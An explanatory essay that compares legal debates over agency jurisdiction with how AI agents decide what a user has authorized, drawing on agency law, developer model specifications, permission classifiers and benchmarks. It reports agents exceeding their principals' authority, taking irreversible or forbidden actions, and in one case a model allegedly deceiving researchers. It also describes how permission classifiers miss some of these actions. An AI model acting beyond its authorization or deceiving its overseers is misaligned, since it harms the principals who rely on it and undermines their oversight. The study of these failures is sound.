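For Scalia, any agency action that violates the statute is ultra vires. The Supreme Court (2025) used the term much more narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The commission had licensed a private company to store nuclear waste in West Texas. By law, only a party to the licensing proceeding could challenge the license in court. Texas had only sent comments, and the commission had refused to let Fasken, a local landowner, join the proceeding. Texas and Fasken argued that they could sue anyway because the license was ultra vires.

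The Court rejected this by six votes to three. It held that such a suit is available only when an agency has acted entirely "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. In its view, Texas and Fasken had presented a typical argument about statutory authority as a claim of this kind. They also had another way into court, since they could have sought review of a refusal to let them join the proceeding. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* notes that Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, repeated his own description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) cites at least two legal experts who said the ruling may limit this kind of review.

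Under the decision, the legal consequences of an agency's error depend on how extreme it is. An ordinary mistake about statutory authority may stand if nobody entitled to sue does so, while an extreme one can be challenged even if no statute allows the suit. This counts against Scalia's claim that there is no principled basis for setting some errors apart.

Judges can probably apply the test without deciding what counts as jurisdictional, though. Its wording goes back to *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board had power to decide which employees should bargain together, but Congress had forbidden it to group professional employees with others unless the professionals voted for it. The board put nine other employees in with 233 professionals and refused to hold a vote. The Supreme Court allowed the professionals' association to sue, and the suit succeeded because the board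 had broken a plain prohibition. Nobody doubted that the board could define bargaining groups, so its mistake was in how it used that power.

A judge applying *NRC v. Texas* can therefore look for a specific prohibition and ask whether the agency clearly violated it. That inquiry is consistent with Scalia's view that courts should strictly enforce clear limits. If he was right that breaking any statutory limit exceeds an agency's power, the separate requirement that the agency exceed its delegated powers adds little. The test may even work badly for the purest jurisdictional errors. An agency that regulated a subject Congress had never given it would be acting without any power, but a challenger might be unable to find a specific prohibition it had violated.

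## Whether instructions to an AI agent contain the same line

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act for a person or company (its principal), for example by sending messages or changing account settings. Like Congress, a principal delegates in a few words and cannot list every step, so the agent has to interpret the instruction before acting. The questions it faces also seem to fall into two kinds, whether it may do something and how it should do it.

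Suppose a company rents its computers from a cloud provider that charges by the month. A manager gives an AI agent administrator access to the account and writes, "Reduce our cloud bill." The AI agent finds four ways to save money:

- delete servers that nobody has used for months;
- cancel a contract with an outside firm that monitors the servers;
- move customer data to a data center abroad, where storage is cheaper;
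- switch off the nightly backups.

All four actions are means to the task because each would lower the bill, but only deleting idle servers looks like a routine part of it. Cancelling the contract changes the company's legal relations with another firm. Moving the data may bring it under a foreign country's laws and break promises to customers, and switching off backups puts the company at risk of a loss. A manager might want to grant or withhold these three powers separately.

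As with the FCC's tower rule, any of the actions can be redescribed. Deleting a server can be described as exercising a power to destroy company property, and switching off backups as a detail of how much storage to buy. Administrator access does not settle the matter either, because it can let the AI agent do things it is not permitted to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the law sometimes infers a person's authority from the position they hold, so the access is some evidence of what the company wanted. But the evidence is weak if the manager granted full access only because narrower access took longer to set up.

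### How the wording changes the answer

The manager could have written the instruction in several ways. The table gives a plausible answer to whether each wording authorizes each action.

| Action | "Reduce our cloud bill." | "Delete idle servers to reduce our cloud bill." | "Reduce our cloud bill, and cancel contracts if you need to." | "Reduce our cloud bill without putting any data at risk." |
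|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete idle servers | Probably | Yes | Probably | Only if they hold nothing the company needs |
| Cancel the monitoring contract | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it is needed | Doubtful |
| Move customer data abroad | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| Switch off backups | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. A manager willing to cancel contracts may be willing to accept other drastic measures. Or the manager may have mentioned only contracts because the AI agent was not supposed to do anything else drastic. Lawyers often read statutes in the second way, as Judge Walker did in the herring boat case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the study of statutes to AI, and cites Scalia's book *A Matter of Interpretation* and research on how politicians control agencies.

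The words about data in the last version work like the saving clause in the wireless statute. They were probably meant for backups and customer records, but they make the easiest case harder, because an idle server may hold the only copy of some old accounts. Whether any of the four actions is a means or a separate power depends on what the manager wrote, not on the nature of the action, much as Congress can stipulate which side of a line a requirement falls on.

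### One question about what the principal authorized

On one view, which applies Scalia's argument to software, the only question about each of an AI agent's actions is whether the company authorized it. The agent may delete idle servers if the company authorized that, whether deletion is a means or a power, and it may not switch off backups without authorization, even if that is called a choice of method. However the action is classified, the agent has to interpret the same instruction using the same evidence about what the company wants.

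The private law of agency gives this view considerable support. It governs people, called agents, who act for others, called principals, as a broker acts for a client, and is not about government agencies. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces an influential summary of the American rules, under which an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take the action.

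Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Open Casebook, a site with teaching materials for law students, gives the example of someone who agrees to repair another person's brakes. The owner surely does not have to authorize using a half-inch socket, and ordering the necessary parts is probably incidental to the repair. Opening a research laboratory to develop new braking technology is not incidental, even if it would eventually produce better brakes.

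This rule deliberately ties an agent's authority to the means of doing the task. An agent often has authority to do something because it is a sensible means to the task, so working out what the agent may do requires thinking about how to do the task. The section's test applies to the agent's understanding at the moment "when the agent determines how to act".

An agent who takes an ordinary step may also exercise a larger power. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about roofers who ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The package displayed the terms of an agreement, and the court held that those terms bound the homeowners. The roofers therefore committed the homeowners to a contract by opening a package, which is an ordinary part of laying a roof.

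Several legal scholars have applied these rules to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, a statement of what a program is supposed to do. Agents often have to act without a full specification, it adds, and implied authority fills the gap. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), even written instructions do not fully define an agent's authority, because the agent still has discretion when it acts. The article asks whether implied authority would cover choosing the most expensive service available. That seems to be a question of method, but it becomes a question of authority if the price is high enough, much as the minimum salary did in the overtime cases.

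Agency law has some separate rules on what an agent must or may do and on the limits of its authority. These rules do not establish separate questions here, since what the task requires helps determine what exceeds the agent's authority. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) mentions a duty to follow lawful instructions alongside a duty to act only within one's authority. North Dakota's statutes have one section on an agent's authority to do necessary acts and another on not exceeding authority.

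All of this applies to AI only by analogy. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal.

### Why permission might still come first

Under agency law, an act's usefulness can help to authorize it, but many useful acts remain unauthorized. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reads someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip. The information would help, but the person never offered it.

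The principal's approval can also settle one question without settling the other. If the manager approves cancelling the monitoring contract, the AI agent has authority to cancel it, but cancelling may still be a poor way to save money because the exit fee may be larger than the savings. The agent's authority depends on what the company has agreed to, whereas the best method also depends on facts that the company's agreement cannot change. This is a good reason to think the questions differ, even though the same evidence often bears on both.

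Defenders of a separate question can add that overstepping usually costs more than choosing a poor method. A simple calculation shows why that might matter. Let *p* be the probability that the company authorized an action, *S* the saving if it did, *L* the net loss if it did not, and *c* the cost of asking, including any delay. Assume that the manager answers correctly and the AI agent respects the answer. Then, on average:

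- acting at once is worth *pS* − (1 − *p*)*L*;
- asking first is worth *pS* − *c*.

Asking is better whenever (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. The saving *S* appears in both lines and cancels out, so the size of the saving does not affect whether the AI agent should act without asking.

Suppose the AI agent is 99 percent sure that it may delete a server, and a wrongful deletion would cost $500. The expected loss is $5, less than the $20 it might cost to interrupt a manager, so it need not ask. If it is 90 percent sure that it may delete the backups, and a mistake would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 and it should ask. An agent that considered only which action saved the most would miss this difference.

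Someone who thinks jurisdiction and interpretation are a single question can accept the calculation. A reasonable agent already considers the possible loss when interpreting an instruction, because few managers would implicitly agree to lose their backups. Exceeding authority is also not always more harmful than making a mistake within it. Deleting servers in the wrong order could take down the company's website even if the company had authorized every deletion, while cancelling a $10 subscription without authority would do little harm. An agent that checked only whether it had permission would catch the second mistake but not the first.

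The better argument for a separate question is that an AI agent focused on its task may not interpret the instruction reasonably. It may treat whatever lowers the bill as something the company wants. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an AI agent went beyond the scope of its principal's instruction, although neither meant harm. In some cases the pressure to overstep came from the instruction itself, and in others from something the agent encountered during the task. These cases show that the mistake happens, but not how often, or whether a separate question would have prevented it.

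### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI developers have written rules about how a model should interpret a task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public rules for its models, came close to making permission a separate question. It required the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which set out the sub-goals the model could pursue, the side effects it could cause and the points at which it had to stop for approval. The model had to stay within this scope even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. A separate rule required the model to minimize side effects within the scope and prefer steps that were easy to reverse.

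But the scope also covered much of how the work was to be done. OpenAI suggested recording it with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and the model proposes a scope with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. The manager with the cloud bill could use such a record to rule out any change to the backups. However, the record also had a field for additional details in prose, which an AI agent would have to interpret like any other instruction.

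OpenAI also wanted the model to ask first in some cases where permission was clear. If a user told it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, it was supposed to offer to archive the emails and show the user a list of the newsletters before doing anything, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

OpenAI required explicit authorization for a few high-risk activities, such as hacking and acquiring resources. This resembles the major questions doctrine, because a plausible inference from the instruction is not enough. The agent must consider permission as a separate question, but only for those activities.

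OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar in philosophy to the old one, but that users can now explicitly override the rule on side effects. The new version also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

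Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version under which the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So even if the AI agent correctly predicts that the manager would give up the backups after seeing the savings, it does not yet have the manager's agreement. The Restatement makes a similar distinction. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes it, an agent has actual authority only if they reasonably believe that the principal "has consented".

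The new version also contains an example that fits either description. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that an AI agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. Perhaps the user never authorized payments to the new account, or perhaps asking is just a careful way to make an authorized payment. The agent should ask in either case, so it doesn't need to decide which description is right.

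Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Its account of helpfulness tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. When Claude fixes one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

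Under this advice, the limits of a task are part of the meaning of the request. Claude would consider what the user most plausibly wanted, rather than first deciding whether it had the power to fix the other bugs and then deciding how to fix them. For the cloud bill, that might mean deleting the idle servers and mentioning that the monitoring contract was expensive, without cancelling it.

Anthropic has hard constraints that Claude should never violate, and OpenAI has "root" rules that no user can override. These rules do raise a separate question of permission, but the question is whether a principal could authorize an action, not whether it did. The rules are closer to the constitutional limits on what Congress may delegate than to the limits in an agency's statute.

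Askell and colleagues also think clear rules make the most sense where errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. By that reasoning, a company could make a fixed rule about backups and leave the choice of servers to judgment, and the rule would be separate because the company had decided to separate it.

### Where the comparison with government agencies fails

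An AI agent can often ask its principal before it acts. The FCC could not quickly find out from Congress what it had meant by "a reasonable period of time", but the manager can settle in one sentence whether the AI agent may cancel contracts. An unclear line therefore does less harm, because the agent does not have to find exactly where its authority ends as long as it notices that it may be getting close. To notice that, it still has to consider permission in some form. It also cannot ask about everything. OpenAI warned in 2025 that confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving every request.

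Courts are also less likely to be involved with AI agents. For agencies, the distinction mattered mainly because it affected judicial review, but a court might never review what an AI agent did to a cloud account. Without that review, the distinction matters only if it changes what the AI agent does.

If a dispute does reach a court, the parties may again have an incentive to relabel questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that principals often try to escape liability by arguing that the agent went beyond its authority. If customers sued over the data that the AI agent moved abroad, the company would have reason to argue that moving data abroad was a separate power it never granted, while the customers would have reason to call the move ordinary cost-cutting.

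Some of an AI agent's actions cannot be undone. A court can set aside an FCC regulation, but a deleted server is gone whether or not anyone authorized the deletion. Of the four actions, only cancelling the contract is a legal act that might fail for lack of authority. Even an unauthorized cancellation might take effect under the doctrine of ostensible authority, if the company had led the monitoring firm to believe that the agent could cancel and the firm had reasonably relied on that impression.

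Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to whether it looks like a means or a separate power. Deleting idle servers is the most obvious means to the task, but it could destroy the only copy of some records. Cancelling the contract looks much more like a separate power, yet the company might be able to sign it again the next day. The company can bring its data back from abroad, but not any copies that others made there. Switching the backups on again is enough unless a disk has failed in the meantime. An AI agent that paused only before using a separate power would delete the servers, and one that paused only before taking an irreversible action might cancel the contract.

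## Tests of AI agents that check permission separately from method

Many developers add a separate permission check to an AI agent rather than rely on the agent to notice when it is reaching the edge of its authority. One component works out how to do the task, and another approves or refuses each action before the agent carries it out. This separation resembles the distinction between jurisdiction and ordinary interpretation that Scalia rejected for government agencies, so these systems' errors are some evidence of how well anyone can draw it.

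### How a permission check works

One simple check uses an access token, a digital credential that lists what its holder may do. In OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user inside another, these permissions are called scopes. A scope such as "files.read" lets an AI agent read files but not change them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes work in which the system selects a token's scopes by how closely they match the meaning of the task.

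Other systems compare every action with a written policy. *Progent* (2025) presents software that checks each tool call an AI agent makes against a set of rules. People can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request and update them during the task. The model is told to allow only the actions necessary to complete the task, so permission again depends on method, much as it does in the Restatement of Agency. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

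A check can also combine a list with a second model. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of AI agents that delegate work to one another, the system finds the rule for a tool by its exact name and compares the details of the call with the scope in that rule. If the comparison is inconclusive, a separate model, instructed to "judge scope only", decides whether the call is within the scope. A call within the scope then goes ahead, needs the user's approval or fails, depending on the rule.

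Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains a check that many programmers now use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replaces the person who would otherwise click "approve". In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may be on the user's own computer or on a shared server. The agent proposes to delete a batch of branches from the server, and the check proceeds as follows:

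1. The system looks for the action on a list of safe tools, such as those that only read or search files. Deleting branches is not on the list.
2. It checks whether the action merely edits files inside the project folder, which it would allow automatically. This one does more than that.
3. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving. A quick first pass, which errs on the side of blocking, flags the deletion.
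4. The classifier considers the deletion again, this time reasoning step by step. It looks for a rule against such actions, then for an exception, and then at what the user authorized.
5. It blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion would be irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

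Anthropic wants the classifier to decide whether the user authorized the action, "not just an action related to the user's goal". This separates permission from method. But the classifier is also instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would make nearly every choice of method unauthorized, since users rarely specify the steps. It is workable because the system lets routine actions through before they reach the classifier, and because Anthropic wrote more than twenty rules about which actions to block. In effect, Anthropic has decided where questions of permission begin, as Congress could do for a government agency.

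### Fixed lists and the purposes they miss

A fixed list gives definite answers because the person who writes it has already chosen a level of generality. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets this out formally. It defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources an AI agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types it may not combine. When delegation combines two scopes, the result keeps only what both allow and everything that either forbids:

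S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new scope can therefore never be wider than either of the old ones, and working it out requires no interpretation. But an engineer first has to sort the tools into types of action. If "delete" is a single type, an AI agent that may delete idle servers may also delete any backups among its permitted resources. Its permission would not cover backups if deleting a server and deleting a backup were separate types. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that finer categories make enforcement tighter.

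Even a precise list of permitted operations can allow an agent to act for an unauthorized purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as "files.read" does not record the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the people who may receive them. Suppose an AI agent has permission to read files and send email so that it can circulate a sales report. If it circulates the salary records instead, it has still used only operations on its list.

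Similarly, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth scope can let an AI agent use a transfer function but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension would add such details to the scope, but *Beyond OAuth* argues that every call would then need its own scope, and the user would again have to confirm each step.

Scalia's argument about redescription becomes a practical problem when someone has to define an AI agent's scope. If the scope covers transfers in general, the agent can choose the recipient itself, as a matter of method. If it covers only one transfer to one person, the agent needs permission for every detail of method. Engineers can also choose a scope in between. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), for example, describes permissions for tasks as broad as drafting a financial report and as narrow as creating a database entry. The list of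 permissions is precise at either level, but it does not show which level the user had in mind.

### Error rates in Claude Code

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The full system blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed about nine (17 percent) of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) but had not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history.

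In these nine misses, the classifier understood what the action would do but was wrong about whether it was permitted. This is some reason to think the two questions differ, though nine misses are not many to generalize from.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the same system a harder test, using 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. According to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8 percent of the acceptable ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. Among the rest, the classifier let through 70.3 percent of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones.

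The two miss rates are not directly comparable, because Ji and Li's team deliberately made their prompts ambiguous. Another Claude model also labeled which actions went too far, with some human verification. When a prompt's limits are unclear, an "error" may partly be a disagreement about what the prompt means.

Anthropic later compared the classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, apparently because repetition dulled their attention.

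That is a strong argument for using the classifier, but it has less to do with separability, because one can often recognize a clearly dangerous command without working out what the user authorized. A more relevant incident occurred inside Anthropic, when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Using that role could have accomplished the task, but the classifier detected that the role would have granted more access than the person had requested.

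### Crossing a known limit and missing a question of permission

An AI agent can exceed its instructions in two ways. It may recognize a limit and cross it, like a clerk who knows that large refunds need a manager's signature and issues one without it. Or it may treat a question of permission as one of method, like a clerk who sees the refund only as a way to calm a customer and doesn't consider whether it is allowed. Only the second kind of failure helps much in judging whether permission and method are hard to separate, because in the first the agent understood the limit.

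The two failures can look identical to a user, who usually can't tell whether the agent knew that a change was unwanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 498 cases (7.5 percent) in which an AI agent acted outside the intended scope of its task.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) mostly measured whether AI agents crossed limits they knew about. It gave eight models 30 security tests with explicit limits, each designed so that an agent could reach the goal only by breaking one. The models stayed within the limits in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the forbidden result but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the agent recognizes afterward that it has gone out of scope and looks for a permitted solution. These agents could identify the limit but did not apply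 it when they acted.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* turned its real cases into 286 tasks and ran four models on them, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The researchers counted acts they had identified in advance as outside the instruction, so the figure includes both failures. Setting the models to reason more made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, against 21.6 percent for the others. Asking may have kept them within their authority, or the agents that noticed questions of permission may have been more careful anyway.

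In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the failure to notice a question of permission. They ran Claude Code on 76 coding tasks, each with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with unauthorized actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent when the agent used the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent kept to stated limits much better than to limits it had to infer, as one would expect if it mistook the unstated limits for matters of method.

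The size of the effect is uncertain. It shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points on GLM-4.6 when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks. How often a model overstepped also depended on the software around it. In the main benchmark of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code with the permission check off, but in 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing.

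*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is the most direct test of separability. It gave ten models 156 short scenarios and, for each proposed action, let the model act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, while "Which of the two reports do you mean?" is a request for a fact. A missing fact differs somewhat from a choice of method, but both can remain open after the user has given permission.

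When Pochampally changed an instruction so that it no longer requested the proposed action, every model's willingness to act fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. Three of the models also scored between 97.3 and 100 percent on tests with explicit rules. So the models could usually recognize a question of permission when presented with a particular action.

The models did worse when they had to carry out the tasks themselves. All ten stopped to ask the user less often than when they were judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. This suggests that an AI agent working out how to do a task may overlook a question of permission that it would recognize if asked separately, which is a good reason to build a separate check. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models were no longer shown a proposed action and may sometimes have chosen a safer one that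 needed no approval.

When a model asked only for permission, a plain "yes" resolved the matter 97.5 percent of the time, but it was much less reliable when the question also asked for a missing fact.

OpenAI has treated staying within authorized tasks as a condition of release. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about authorized scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken.

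Astra's worse score for scope could mean that it knowingly exceeded its limits or that it mistook the extra actions for part of the job. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model also tried to deceive researchers. That makes a knowing violation more plausible, but a model could also exceed its task by mistake and conceal it later. The decision to shelve the model does not show that a separate permission check would have prevented the extra actions.

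### Whether people agree on what the user authorized

A permission check can only be as accurate as the standard engineers measure it against, and that standard usually comes from human judgment. If people could not agree on what a user had authorized, there would be less reason to think that permission can be separated from method.

Three computer science students independently labeled Pochampally's scenarios. Their agreement was 0.543 on whether the AI agent should act and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed more on whether the agent should stop than on whether it lacked permission or information. This gives the mirage view some support, although both figures are well above chance.

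The students also distinguished less sharply than the models did between requested and unrequested actions. When the instruction no longer included a request for the action, the share of their votes for acting fell only from 80.6 to 52.8 percent, and in 8 of 12 such scenarios most of them still thought the agent should go ahead. They may have seen the action as incidental to the task, as a court might under the Restatement. But they were deciding what the agent should do, so they may have approved of a helpful act without thinking that the user had authorized it.

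Reviewers still disagreed when the limits were in writing. Five people reviewed 100 runs from the *ScopeBench* tests, and their agreement was 0.64 on a similar scale. They were unanimous on 68 runs, and judged 57 of those to be violations.

Agreement was much higher in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, where a human reviewer and an AI judge gave the same verdict on 97 of 100 runs. Their task was easier because the researchers had already specified which acts were forbidden. In one of the three disputed runs, a user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought these details went beyond "dates", while the AI judge treated them as context. Both agreed on what the agent had sent, so their dispute was about how broadly to read "dates", much like the lawyers' dispute over "pole attachment".

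To avoid such disputes, *MobileGrail* (2026) has reviewers write down the limits of a request before they see what the agent did. This stops them from adjusting the limits to fit the agent's behavior, but another reviewer might have written different limits.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of question they are measuring. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a user asks an AI agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. If the agent forwards either one without asking, the benchmark counts the action as unauthorized. Under Pochampally's definitions, the agent lacks a fact rather than permission, since the user plainly wanted it to forward an email. The 11 models overstepped in 15.2 percent of all runs, and more than half of those cases came from ambiguous requests like this one, so the classification has a large effect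 on the results.

People agree much more readily about what an action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three reviewers sorted 120 software tools by the type of action each could perform, such as deleting, sending or spending, and their agreement was 0.88. In the same study, 34 people approved or refused every action in an AI agent's simulated day. Thirty approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved an unrequested public post about their travels. The researchers had classified both actions as outside the task, so that label did not predict whether people would accept an action.
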